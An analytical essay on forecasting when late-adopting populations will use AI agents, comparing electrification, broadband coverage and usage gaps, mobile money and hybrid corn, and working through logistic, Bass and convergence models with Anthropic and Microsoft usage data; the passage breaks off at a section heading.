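When the researchers counted poles on site in Kenya, they found 21.3% fewer than the project designs specified, although contractors' invoices came within 2% of the budget. Wider gaps between poles can make wires sag and endanger people, though the designs may have included some spare poles. An official who saw only the invoices would have had no reason to suspect a problem. A low detection rate can hide agents' failures in the same way.

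### What carries over to AI agents

The most expensive part of rural electrification was building a line to each house. AI developers don't have to do this for new users because, as Appel and colleagues point out, AI runs on existing digital infrastructure. People without a device or a usable internet connection still face a similar barrier, but a lag of 21 or 27 years is not a sensible starting estimate for everyone else.

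Some costs per user still depend on the size of the group served. Suppose it costs $2 million to make an agent work reliably in one country's main language, tax website and payment system. That is 10 cents each for 20 million likely users, but $10 each for 200,000. A developer would have the same reason to leave out the smaller group as a power company had to avoid a road with one farm a mile. Each task an agent runs also costs money, so a person can have access from the first day and still be unable to afford to use it much.

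The need for complementary equipment and skills carries over most directly to AI agents. For a household, these include a digital identity, a payment account and someone able to check the agent's work. Appel and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck for firms may be the costly work of modernising data and reorganising so that a model has the information it needs. If a government gave every adult a free agent subscription, the Kenyan results suggest that registration would be high and use low, at least among people who lack these things. Counting registrations as adoption would then exaggerate how far the gap had closed.

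The last users may also need an institution willing to serve them at a loss or to pool their costs with other people's. A cooperative or public buyer could pay to adapt an agent for a whole region, including its smaller languages, much as area coverage combined roads with many customers and roads with few. Whether governments should require this is a separate policy question. Masselus (2024) finds rural grids in Rwanda hard to justify by their economic benefits, and turns to arguments from rights and fairness. The same arguments could support a duty to offer agents, but giving agents to people who have no practical way to check or correct them would also spread the harm from the agents' mistakes.

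Farms that got electricity late at least received the same product as the cities, because a kilowatt-hour does the same work anywhere. But an AI agent shaped mainly by its early adopters may serve later ones worse at the same price.

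## What the broadband gap shows about access, use and faulty maps

Farms without electricity had no line to connect to, but most people who are offline today live within reach of a network. That makes broadband a closer comparison for AI agents, which also run on existing infrastructure. According to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, 6.3 billion people (76% of the world's population) use the internet, and 97% live within range of at least a 3G mobile network. At least 21% of people therefore have a signal but don't go online, seven times the share who have no signal.

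### Why the usage gap is so much larger

GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, tracks both gaps each year. The figures below, from its report *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), are shares of the world's population.

| | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | 19% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| Usage gap | 48% | 46% | 41% | 38% |
| Use mobile internet on their own device | 33% | 46% | 53% | 58% |

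Over those nine years the coverage gap shrank from 1.4 billion people to 300 million, while the usage gap shrank only from 3.6 billion to 3.1 billion. According to GSMA (2026), the usage gap was still 3.1 billion at the end of 2025, and 160 million people came online that year, down from 190 million the year before.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic, because when a network reaches a village, its residents move from the coverage gap to the usage gap until they go online. TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens* reports that Africa's coverage gap fell from 41% to 9% between 2015 and 2024, while its usage gap grew by nearly 20 percentage points to 64%. Coverage rose by 32 points, but the share of the population using mobile internet rose by only about 12 points, to 27%. Someone who looked only at the usage gap would have concluded that things were getting worse, although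 the share of Africans online had nearly doubled.

GSMA's usage gap also includes some people who do go online, because GSMA counts people as users only if they go online on their own device. In 2024, another 710 million people used somebody else's device to go online. They account for about half of the difference between GSMA's 3.4 billion non-users and ITU's 2 billion. GSMA's stricter count is probably the better starting point for forecasting the adoption of agents, because few people would want an agent to keep their passwords and payment details on a shared phone.

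The price of a phone is the biggest barrier in the poorer countries GSMA surveyed, followed by a lack of digital skills. At the end of 2025, a basic internet-capable phone cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of a month's income, and 76% in Sub-Saharan Africa. Memory chip prices more than doubled in the six months to early 2026, then rose another 80–90% in the next three months. GSMA attributes the increase to demand from AI data centres, so the growth of AI is raising the price of the phones many late adopters would need to use it.

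Mobile operators have an interest in blaming phones instead of their own charges. ITU's figures support them in most of the world, where the median mobile data plan costs 1.2% of national income per head. But the median is 6.1% in the least developed countries, three times the usual affordability target.

GSMA estimates that Sub-Saharan Africa's usage gap will take more than 30 years to close on recent trends. The history of farm electrification shows that such extrapolations can fail badly when credit or prices change. The gap can't close completely, because GSMA measures it against the whole population, including babies.

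### Differences that remain after people connect

Even if everyone were online, people would still differ widely in what they could do there. In *Second-Level Digital Divide*, Hargittai (2002) asked 54 randomly selected internet users from a New Jersey county to find five things on the web, including tax forms and a comparison of presidential candidates' views on abortion. They had no time limit and could choose a familiar type of computer and browser.

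Half of Hargittai's participants completed all five tasks. Among those who did, the fastest took 2.5 minutes and the slowest 30.3. Nearly everyone found the tax forms, but only 61% found the political comparison. Younger and more experienced users did better, while gender made little difference. The participants were richer and better educated than most internet users, so the range of skill in the whole population was probably wider.

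Later research has mostly confirmed that skills differ, though findings on gender are mixed. A literature review in *A Pandemic for the Good of Digital Literacy?* (2025) describes a recurring pattern in which younger, male and better-educated people have more advanced digital skills. Skills also vary within demographic groups. Hargittai, Piper and Morris, in *From Internet Access to Internet Skills*, found considerable variation among older Americans who were already online.

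People also use the same technology for different purposes. Studies of the early internet found that more educated users spent more of their time on email, news and looking things up, while less educated users spent more on social media. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) looked for a similar divide in 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from 2024 and found something close to the reverse. Schoolwork made up a larger share of use in poorer countries (a rank correlation of −0.64 with income per head), and leisure made up a larger share in richer ones (0.69).

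Poorer populations may not keep using AI mainly to study. Daepp and Slaughter excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations, so their sample consists of committed early users, and in a poor country many of those may be students. If so, the mix of uses will change as other people join.

Language also limited what users could do. People in Asian and African countries wrote to Copilot in English far more than the number of English speakers would suggest, especially where AI models handled the local language poorly. In Egypt, a shortage of internet content in people's own language similarly restricted what they could do online. Someone who reads English with difficulty can still get an answer from a chatbot but may struggle to notice that an agent has misread a form.

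### How the United States overcounted its broadband

Coverage figures are estimates, and for years those for the United States were badly wrong. Twice a year, internet providers filed Form 477 with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator. On it, they listed the census blocks (the smallest areas the census uses) where they offered fixed broadband. A provider could list a block if it served, or could readily serve, a single home or business there. The FCC then counted everyone in the block as having service.

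Suppose a county has ten blocks of 40 homes each. Broadband is available to every home in two blocks, to 10 homes in each of six others, and to no homes in the remaining two. That means 140 of the 400 homes, or 35%, can get service. Under the old rule, the eight blocks with any service count as served, so the official figure is 80%.

Using this method, the FCC reported that 21.3 million Americans lacked broadband at the end of 2017. In 2020 John Busby and Julia Tanberk of the comparison site BroadbandNow entered more than 11,000 addresses into providers' own availability checkers. Many addresses in blocks counted as served had no service, and from these results they estimated that about 42 million Americans lacked broadband. That implies the FCC had wrongly counted about 20 million people as served, although the figure is imprecise because it is extrapolated from a sample.

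Microsoft had published a much higher figure in 2019, estimating from its own telemetry that about 163 million Americans weren't using the internet at broadband speeds. The two estimates are compatible because Microsoft measured use. Its figure included people who could have bought a faster connection but hadn't, as well as people who weren't offered one.

Some of the error came from false filings that the FCC missed. In 2019 the advocacy group Free Press noticed that one small provider, BarrierFree, claimed to serve blocks containing nearly 62 million people. The FCC had been about to announce that 19.4 million people lacked broadband, and it raised the figure to 21.3 million after correcting the filing.

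The maps also determined where subsidies could go. In December 2020 the FCC's Rural Digital Opportunity Fund provisionally awarded $9.2 billion to companies that promised to build networks, but only in blocks where no provider had reported adequate service. In the example county, the 80 homes in the two empty blocks would have qualified, while the 180 unserved homes in partly served blocks would not. Some awards also appeared to cover parking lots and well-served city blocks, and in 2021 the FCC asked the winning bidders to give up those areas.

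Judging a whole block by one house worked worst where service was poorest. A city block may be a few streets across, so if one house can get broadband, its neighbours probably can too. A rural block can cover many square miles, with a cable reaching only one corner. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the FCC's data overstated access on tribal lands, where service was already among the worst in the country. Households with no connection also had difficulty checking the map or complaining about it online. The same problem affects records of AI failures.

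Congress ordered a replacement in March 2020, and the FCC published the first version in November 2022. The new map lists individual homes and businesses. Residents, states and tribes can challenge its entries. By the next version, in May 2023, challengers had disputed the reported service at more than 4 million locations. That version showed 8.3 million homes and businesses without high-speed broadband, about 330,000 more than the first. The federal government then used it to divide $42.45 billion of construction money among the states. But providers still supply the initial claims, so the map's accuracy in any one place depends partly on whether somebody there disputes them.

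Better maps help mainly with the coverage gap, because they show where to build. In North America, GSMA estimates that only 1% of people live outside mobile coverage, while 18% are in the usage gap, including about 60 million people in the United States. The Affordable Connectivity Program, the main federal attempt to reduce the cost of using a connection, took $30 a month off most eligible households' bills. About 23 million households had enrolled when its money ran out in mid-2024. In an FCC survey, 68% of participants said they had no connection or an unreliable one before the program.

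That survey suggests that lower bills can bring people online and keep them there. But it exaggerates the effect, because it covered only people who had signed up and grouped those with patchy service with those who had none. After the discount ended, Lifeline remained, an older programme worth up to $9.25 a month to most participants, while the much larger construction programme went ahead.

### How mobile money reached people without banks

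Poorer populations can sometimes leapfrog, or skip a stage of technology that richer ones went through. Kenyans adopted mobile phones in large numbers although few had ever had a landline, and then used them for payments although most had no bank account. The phone company Safaricom launched the payment service M-Pesa in 2007. A customer hands cash to a local shopkeeper, who credits her phone. She can then send the money by text message to someone who can withdraw it from another shopkeeper.

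Jack and Suri (2014), in *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs*, followed a panel of Kenyan households as the share using M-Pesa rose from 43% to 70%. After a shock such as illness or a lost job, consumption fell by 7% in households that didn't use M-Pesa but didn't measurably fall in those that did. Users received more money from more people, which suggests that cheaper transfers let distant relatives and friends help.

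Households that choose mobile money may differ from others in ways that also protect them from shocks. Jack and Suri addressed this by using the fourfold growth in the number of M-Pesa shopkeepers, which gave some households easier access for reasons largely outside their control. In *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (2016), they compared places where that number grew by different amounts and estimated that M-Pesa lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenya's total, out of poverty. Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019) dispute this estimate, arguing that it neglects failed businesses and growing debt. The poverty estimate also depends more than the 7% result on the assumption that shopkeepers didn't set up where incomes were going to rise anyway.

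M-Pesa spread quickly because much of what it needed already existed. It worked on the cheapest phones, and Safaricom had many customers and many shops selling its airtime. Many Kenyans in cities already sent money home, often by bus or with a friend, so they understood what the service was for. The central bank let a phone company offer it without a banking licence, as long as customers' money was kept in commercial banks. Registration was free, whereas few of the rural households in Lee and colleagues' study would pay $171 for electricity.

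Kenya has had less success with mobile internet than with mobile money. GSMA lists Kenya among the countries where internet use has grown strongly, yet it counts about 40 million Kenyans in the usage gap. Using the internet requires a more expensive phone and more skill than M-Pesa, which worked on a basic phone.

### What to expect of agents

Agents will probably have a small coverage gap and a large usage gap. Suppose a developer launches an agent in countries with 200 million adults who couldn't get it before, and 5% adopt it in the first year. The coverage gap shrinks by 200 million people, but the usage gap grows by 190 million. The developer could truthfully announce a large expansion of access even though 95% of those adults had not adopted the agent.

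The map error is also easy to repeat with AI agents. If a developer lists a language as supported because its agent passed tests on standard written text, it may be counting speakers of every dialect as served based on evidence from only a few. Similarly, a national adoption rate can combine heavy use in the capital with almost none elsewhere. A forecaster should find out how large an area or group each figure covers and how much evidence is required to count all of it as served. Checking even a few dozen cases directly, as Busby and Tanberk did with addresses, can reveal errors that further analysis of the original data would miss.

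Leapfrogging is most likely where an agent works through something people already have, such as a messaging app on a cheap phone, and does a job they already need done. A voice agent that sends money or renews a permit might meet both conditions, but an agent that requires a laptop, a credit card and good English does not.

The comparison with broadband is weakest on skills. Someone who couldn't have found the tax forms in Hargittai's study could ask an agent for them, so she needs less skill to begin, but she may need more skill to notice that the agent has filled in the wrong form. Agents could spread faster among less skilled people than the internet did, while leaving them with less oversight of the result.

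Some evidence suggests that education matters less for adopting AI than it did for the internet. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, compared 16 European countries' use of generative AI in 2025 with their use of the internet in the year when it was about as common. In Spain, 50.6% of people with higher education and 20.2% of those with the least education had recently used generative AI. In 2003, when a similar share of Spaniards were online, 71.2% and 14.9% of these groups used the internet. Across the 16 countries, the median gap between the two groups was 28.6 percentage points for AI and 56.4 for the internet.

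The true difference between the education gaps for AI and the internet may be much smaller. People still at school count as less educated in these surveys, and many of them use AI. When Watanabe matched the years to allow for changes in education levels, AI's advantage fell to about 10 points, and only seven or eight countries remained in the comparison. The original 16 countries also exclude most of those where the internet spread early. Agents need more accounts and more checking than chatbots do, so their education gap could be closer to the internet's.

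## Turning past diffusion into a forecast with dates

The spread of electricity and broadband shows what holds late adopters back, but anyone planning for AI agents also needs rough dates. Forecasters usually estimate them by fitting a curve to adoption so far and extending it. They have to find out which assumptions behind the curve can shift the dates by years and which barely affect them.

### The logistic curve and hybrid corn

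The simplest S-shaped curve is the logistic:

adoption = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the adoption ceiling, r is the speed, t is the date, and m is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, the log-odds of adoption, ln(adopters ÷ non-adopters), rise by r every year. At 20% adoption the log-odds are ln(20 ÷ 80), or −1.39, and at 50% they are zero. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) recommends the ratio of adopters to non-adopters for historical data because it grows exponentially throughout, while a technology's share of the total levels off near the ceiling. On a logarithmic scale the ratio forms a straight line, which is easy to extend.

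Log-odds also show a constant lag that percentage points hide. The two invented populations described earlier are always two years apart, and their gap in log-odds stays at about 2. Dividing that gap by their speed of 1 per year gives the two-year lag. This works only if both populations have the same speed and the same ceiling.

In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Griliches fitted logistic curves to the adoption of hybrid seed in American states and farming districts. He reduced the differences between places to three numbers: when adoption started, how fast it went and the level at which it stopped. He explained the results in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960).

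He dated the start from the year when an area planted 10% of its corn acreage with hybrids. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. The South started later partly because breeders had to develop hybrids for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first to the places with the most corn to plant. Hybrids also spread faster from east to west than from north to south, partly because places at the same latitude have similar growing seasons and could often use the same seed.

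Griliches measured how fast each area adopted hybrid corn in log-odds per year. A rate of 1.00 means that an area takes four years to go from 12% to 88% adoption, and 0.5 means eight years. Hybrids yielded 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn nearly everywhere, so farmers with good land gained more bushels per acre and switched faster.

Adoption ceilings varied just as widely. By 1959 most of the Corn Belt was close to 100%, and the South was heading for 70 to 80%. The western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota had stopped at 30 to 60%, because hybrid seed was profitable there only on better or irrigated land. Griliches warned that better hybrids or a better market for corn would change these ceilings.

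When two areas adopt at different speeds, the lag between them changes as adoption proceeds, as happened with farm electricity. Suppose one area reaches 10% in 1936 and has a speed of 1.00, while another reaches 10% in 1948 and has a speed of 0.5. If both have a ceiling of 100%, the first reaches 90% in 1940 and the second late in 1956. The lag grows from 12 years to about 16.

Hybrid corn is a useful comparison for agents because launching a hybrid in one place did little for places that needed a different one. The start date for agents in a country is probably when one first works reliably with the local language, official websites and payment systems, which may be well after the global launch. The corn figures differ from agent adoption because they measure acreage. Almost no farmer planted his whole crop with hybrids the first time, so the figures mix how many farmers adopted hybrids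 with how much each one planted.

The logistic curve does not include the causes of adoption. Griliches later described time in his curve as "essentially exogenous", which means that adoption rises simply because years pass. To account for a price cut or a much better AI model, the forecaster has to change the curve's speed or ceiling by hand.

### The Bass model

The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, separates two reasons for adopting. Some people adopt because of advertising or their own needs, whatever others do, and others copy people who already have the product. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far, then:

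new adopters per year = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

Here, p is the strength of the outside push and q is the strength of imitation. If p is 0.02 and q is 0.4, both invented values, the yearly adoption rate is 2% at launch, 11% once half of people have adopted, and 3.8% once nine-tenths have. If p is zero, the formula becomes the logistic curve.

A weak outside push (p) can greatly delay adoption in a late region. At the values above, adoption reaches 10% of its ceiling after 2.9 years. If p is a tenth as large, perhaps because no company advertises or sells the product locally, reaching 10% takes 7.8 years, even though people copy one another just as readily.

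The Bass model describes first-time adoption, so it suits products that people buy once. Past-month use of agents can fall when people quit, and the model has no term for that. The forecaster also has to supply the ceiling on adoption.

### How long earlier technologies took

Agents have too short a record in most countries to fit either curve, so forecasters often use adoption lags from older technologies. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

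Later estimates are similar. The manuscript of *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* gives an average of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries, and *How do new technologies diffuse* gives 41 years for 31 technologies. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each study builds on the model and data of the one before.

All three averages measure the time from a technology's invention to its adoption in a country, not the lag between a rich country and a poor one. If the rich country adopts a technology 20 years after its invention and the poor country adopts it after 45, the poor country is 25 years behind. A forecaster who used 45 years as the lag would nearly double it.

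Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, separated when a technology arrives from how intensively people then use it. Over two centuries, poor countries' adoption lags shrank towards those of rich countries, but their intensity of use fell further behind. The difference in lags accounts for a significant part of the nineteenth-century divergence in incomes between countries, and the difference in intensity accounts for the twentieth-century divergence. *How do new technologies diffuse* puts average intensity in developing economies at about 53% of that in advanced ones.

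If agents follow the same pattern, they will reach most countries soon after launch and then do far fewer tasks per person in the poorer ones. The pattern may be weakening. The gap in how intensively countries use technologies has begun to narrow, according to text accompanying *Average number of years to adopt selected technologies by year of invention*, a chart covering 1750 to 2025 that circulates without the name of its parent report. This evidence is thin, but it is a reason not to treat the divergence as inevitable.

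Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not spread along a logistic curve once the measure includes how much each adopter uses them. A logistic curve may therefore fit the share of adults who use agents, but a forecaster has no good reason to fit one to the number of tasks that agents do, because the number of tasks per user has no obvious ceiling.

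Comin and colleagues also found that countries' levels of adoption of a typical technology converged by about 4% a year, which would halve a gap in roughly 17 years. Technologies developed since 1925 converged three times as fast as older ones. If 4% is an average of the two groups, the newer technologies converged by between 4% and 12% a year, and their gaps halved in 5 to 17 years. That range is a better starting point for agents than the 4% average, which includes steamships and the telegraph.

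New technologies can also take decades to spread within one country. Kalyani and colleagues (2025) tracked American jobs related to new technologies and found that hiring took around 50 years to disperse fully across the country. But they measured hiring, and consumers can start using a product long before local employers need specialists in it.

### When the South might reach the North's present level

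Whether the divide in AI use is widening depends on how it is measured. In Microsoft's series, the gap between the Global North and South has grown in percentage points, reaching 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026 as reported by อินโฟเควสท์, while the ratio has hardly changed. In log-odds, the gap rose from 0.69 in the second half of 2025 to 0.73 in the first quarter of 2026 and 0.74 in the second. Rounding in the published percentages could alone explain the last increase, so the log-odds support some widening around the turn of the year but nothing definite since.

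The same figures give a date for the South to reach 28.8%, the North's level in the second quarter of 2026:

1. The South went from 14.1% to 16.2%. In log-odds, that is a rise from −1.807 to −1.643, or 0.164.
2. The midpoints of the two periods, the start of October 2025 and the middle of May 2026, are 7.5 months apart. The South therefore gained about 0.022 a month.
3. The log-odds of 28.8% are −0.905, which is 0.738 above the South's latest figure.
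4. Dividing 0.738 by the monthly gain gives about 34 months, which leads to March 2029.

If the North also kept its recent pace, it would be at about 51% in March 2029, and its lead over the South would have grown to 22 points.

The calculation assumes a ceiling of 100%, though nobody expects adoption to get that high. A lower ceiling changes both the South's measured speed of adoption and its distance from the target. To use a lower ceiling K, the forecaster repeats the steps with ln(adoption ÷ (K − adoption)). K could be 48.2%, Microsoft's figure for the share of the South's population with basic digital skills. But that share will presumably rise, and some people use chatbots without such skills.

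| Assumed ceiling in the South | Months to reach 28.8%, at the pace since late 2025 | The same, if each figure describes the end of its period | Months at the pace since early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 34 | 27 | 40 |
| 48.2% | 40 | 32 | 48 |
| 40% | 45 | 36 | 54 |
| 35% | 52 | 41 | 62 |
| 30% | 81 | 65 | 98 |
| Below 28.8% | Never | Never | Never |

The ceiling matters most when it is close to the target. Cutting it from 100% to 48.2% adds about six months to the first estimate, while cutting it from 35% to 30% adds more than two years. A forecaster who expects at least half of adults in the South to use AI eventually therefore needs a less precise estimate of the ceiling.

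The dates of the data matter about as much as a plausible change in the ceiling. Microsoft has described its figure for the second half of 2025 as the position at the end of that year. If that is accurate and the second-quarter figure describes the end of June, the South made the same gain in six months instead of 7.5, and the estimate falls from 34 months to 27. The figure for early 2025 is harder to date because *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pooled data going back to late 2024.

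More careful curve fitting won't reveal the ceiling. Curves with ceilings of 100% and 30% can both be drawn through the South's figures for late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. In the quarter between, they differ by about 0.03 percentage points, which is too little to detect because Microsoft publishes its figures to the nearest 0.1. By March 2029, the curve with the 100% ceiling is at 28.8% and the other is at 24.2%.

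*Beyond S-curves* (2022) points out that S-curve fits are least certain early on, when a forecast would be most useful, and become reliable only after most of the growth has happened. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, some researchers don't trust any estimate of the ceiling made before the curve reaches its midpoint. At 16.2%, the South is still below the midpoint if its ceiling is above 32.4%.

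Early fits also tend to underestimate the ceiling. *Forecasting* warns that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. Judging a ceiling by eye carries a similar risk. When Misra and colleagues plotted adoption against national income, they saw it levelling off at 25 to 40% and suggested a potential ceiling "given current conditions". About a year later, all ten leading countries were above 43%, and France had gone from 40.9% to 49.6%. The plot compared countries at one moment, which is weak evidence of where adoption in any one country will stop.

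*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) makes a more fundamental objection. If early adopters differ from everyone else in how they behave and whom they influence, data on their adoption contain no information about where adoption will level off, and fitting a curve to those data produces false certainty. AI agents have this problem, since Comet's first users were disproportionately people in technology, finance and academia. Their enthusiasm can't show how many shopkeepers or pensioners will eventually use an agent.

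### Anthropic's forecast for American states

Anthropic took a different approach, which avoids choosing a ceiling by asking how quickly places become alike. In the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared the usage index of each American state in August and November 2025. It assumed that every state is heading for an index of 1, and that the logarithm of the index shrinks by a constant factor β each quarter:

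ln(index this quarter) = β × ln(index last quarter)

The half-life is the time it takes for that logarithm to halve, which is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(β) quarters. If β is 1, nothing converges. The table shows what the company's estimates imply, with the last three columns calculated from β.

| How Anthropic obtained β | β | Half-life | Time to close 90% of the gap | A state at 2.0, one year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
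| Simple regression | 0.77 | 8 months | 2.2 years | 1.28 |
| Corrected for noise, larger states count for more | 0.86 | 14 months | 3.8 years | 1.46 |
| Corrected for noise, all states count equally | 0.89 | 18 months | 4.9 years | 1.54 |
| Benchmark for twentieth-century technologies | 0.99 | 17 years | 57 years | 1.95 |

From these estimates, Anthropic forecast that use per person would be equal across the states in two to five years. It called this about ten times as fast as the spread of important twentieth-century technologies, citing Kalyani and colleagues' figure of 50 years. The tenfold figure is rough at best, because it compares use of one chatbot with the location of jobs. The 50-year benchmark is reasonable, because a β of 0.99 a quarter works out to almost exactly the 4% a year that Comin and colleagues found between countries.

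The simple regression overstates the speed of convergence because each state's index comes from a sample of conversations. Suppose two states both have a true index of 1.0, but by chance the August sample gives one of them 1.2 and the other 0.8. The November sampling errors are independent of August's, so on average both states will score near 1.0. The regression would then show complete convergence in three months, although neither state's use has changed.

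The size of the bias depends on how much of the measured variation is noise:

estimated β ≈ true β × (true variation ÷ measured variation)

If noise makes up 15% of the variation in August and the states aren't converging at all, the regression will give a β of about 0.85. A forecaster would then predict that the states will close 90% of the gap in three and a half years. If noise accounts for all of the difference between Anthropic's 0.77 and 0.89, it made up about 13% of the measured variation.

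To correct for this, Anthropic replaced each state's measured August index with one predicted from the state's mix of occupations. The occupation data come from a separate source, so they don't share the index's sampling errors. The correction fails if a state's occupations also affect how quickly its use grows afterwards, for example because programmers adopt each new coding feature first.

The corrected estimates are also much less certain. Only the 0.89 estimate is statistically distinguishable from 1, and only at the lenient 10% level. On that evidence alone, the states might not have been converging.

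The spread between states provides a second check, because random errors of constant size reshuffle the states but shouldn't reduce the spread. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when every state has the same index, fell from 0.37 to 0.32. This 14% drop in one quarter is close to what the corrected estimates would suggest. Some real convergence therefore seems likely, unless the November data were less noisy.

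The same fall in the Gini coefficient can also give very different forecasts, depending on how it is extrapolated. Anthropic noted that if the coefficient kept falling by 0.05 a quarter, the states would be equal in roughly two years. If it kept falling by 14% a quarter instead, inequality would take four years to drop by 90% and would never quite disappear.

In March, with one more quarter of data, Anthropic (2026) revised its forecast from 2–5 years to 5–9 years. The states were still converging, but more slowly. If equality again means closing 90% of the gap, β is now between about 0.89 and 0.94. The two forecast ranges meet only at five years, which suggests that the first reflected differences between methods but not the larger uncertainty about whether one autumn was typical.

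August and November may not have been comparable, because most American students are on holiday in August and studying in November. Coursework made up 19% of Claude conversations that November. If students are spread more evenly across the states than programmers are, the start of term would make usage look more equal without any lasting change.

Claude use may also never become equal across states. Anthropic found that the share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation between them. Virginia will probably still have more programmers than Mississippi in 2035. If people in those jobs keep using Claude more than other workers do, the gap between states will stop shrinking before it closes.

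Countries have shown no such convergence. Anthropic found little change in inequality between them from August to November 2025. By February 2026 use had become slightly more concentrated, with the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounting for 48% of the population-adjusted total, up from 45%. Part of that rise might be seasonal, since students in some countries were on winter break and coursework makes up a larger share of use in poorer countries. Even so, these data don't justify applying the American half-life to the world. A forecaster who did so, with a β of 0.89, would expect a country with an index of 0.25 to reach 0.42 within a year.

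### Choosing comparisons and stating uncertainty

A comparison technology should have faced the same obstacle that is slowing the adoption of agents in the population. Hybrid corn suits a country where agents still need to be adapted to the local language and institutions. Mobile internet suits one where people lack phones or skills, and M-Pesa suits an agent that does a familiar job on phones people already own. If the obstacle isn't known, the forecaster should use several comparisons and report all the results, even if they differ.

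The comparison should also measure the same thing as the forecast. The measured speed of adoption for the same technology can differ depending on whether it is counted in acres, households, jobs, conversations or people. The size of the population also matters, because a figure for the whole Global South averages over countries that started at different times, which makes its curve flatter than that of a typical country within it.

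Lists of historical technologies are biased because they consist mostly of technologies that succeeded. Comin and Mestieri, for example, chose major ones. A forecaster who uses only such lists assumes that agents will succeed everywhere and that only the date is uncertain. Forecasters should assign some probability to agents stalling in a region, or to another product replacing them first.

Suppose 1% of adults in a region use agents today and a ministry wants to know when 10% will. The table applies adoption speeds from four past cases, with a ceiling of 100%. The farm speed is based on electrification, which rose from 10.9% of farms in 1935 to 78% in mid-1949.

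| Comparison | Speed (log-odds per year) | Years from 1% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn in an area with a speed of 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.4 |
| Hybrid corn in an area with a speed of 0.5 | 0.50 | 4.8 |
| Generative AI in the Global South, late 2025 to mid-2026 | 0.26 | 9 |
| Electricity on American farms, 1935 to 1949 | 0.23 | 10 |

The estimate ranges from about two years to ten. Lowering the ceiling, meaning the share of people who will eventually use agents, to 30% would add only about a tenth to each figure, so for now the ministry should focus on measuring how fast adoption is growing. Two surveys a year apart would help more than debating the ceiling, which becomes worth studying once adoption reaches a sizeable fraction of it.

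Testing the method on existing data gives a minimum for its error. Extending the Microsoft series from its figures for late 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 would have predicted 16.3% for the South and 29.5% for the North in the second quarter. The actual figures were 16.2% and 28.8%. An error of 0.7 points in the North after only three months should make a forecaster wary of naming a specific month three years ahead.

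The published forecast should name the data series, the level of adoption, a range of dates and a probability. For the South, a reasonable version might be a 70% chance that Microsoft's series reaches 28.8% between late 2028 and the end of 2031, a 10% chance that it does so earlier, and a 20% chance of later or never. These probabilities are judgements. The range of dates covers nearly all the results above for ceilings of 35% or more, and the remaining 30% allows for lower ceilings, changes in Microsoft's method and events that no curve includes. The forecaster should also decide in advance what would change the probabilities. The South gained 0.8 points in the second quarter of 2026, so two consecutive quarters with gains below 0.5 points would be a good reason to make the dates later.

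## Forecasting which populations will adopt agents late

Some populations within the Global South will probably adopt agents years after others. To predict which will be late, a forecaster needs characteristics that are measurable today and have correlated with early or late use of AI. Almost all the evidence concerns chatbots, so the forecaster also needs to judge whether each characteristic matters more or less for agents.

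### Income

In September 2025, Anthropic estimated that 1% higher GDP per head is associated with about 0.7% more Claude use per head, and it found the same relationship in new data in January 2026. At that rate, a country half as rich as another would have about 38% less use per head. The company concluded that GDP per head is a good explanation for uneven adoption around the world.

*What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) disputes that conclusion. It splits the countries into three equal groups by income and fits a separate line to each. Among the 37 middle-income countries that remain after excluding the Seychelles, the slope falls to 0.44, and income explains only about 17% of the variation in use. At that slope, a country half as rich would have 26% less use.

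The 17% figure is weaker evidence against Anthropic than it looks. Suppose income explains 70% of the variation in use across all countries, and log incomes are evenly spaced. The middle third of countries then has a ninth of the overall variance in log income, so with the same slope, income would explain about 21% of the variation in use within that group.

The lower slope is a more serious challenge, because narrowing the range of incomes doesn't by itself make a slope smaller. But the estimate is imprecise: the 37 countries and the 17% imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8, which includes Anthropic's 0.7. The author got almost the same slope from Anthropic's earlier data, though from largely the same countries. The author also faults Anthropic for including the Seychelles, but Anthropic had left it out.

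Another objection in the reanalysis is that low Claude use may only mean that people prefer ChatGPT or a local product. This could explain low use in individual countries, but not the broad pattern. Misra and colleagues found that AI use rises with GDP per head in Microsoft's data, which aren't limited to Claude, and *How are AI agents used?* cites studies that found the same relationship for ChatGPT and Perplexity.

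Anthropic has shown that rich countries use AI more than poor ones, but income poorly predicts how middle-income countries rank in AI use, as the reanalysis has shown. If one middle-income country is 20% richer than another, the two estimates of how use rises with income imply that it will use AI 14% or 8% more, and other differences between the countries could easily outweigh either gap. Neither analysis shows that income itself causes use, and Anthropic acknowledges that income may be a proxy for other conditions.

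### Price, electricity and connection

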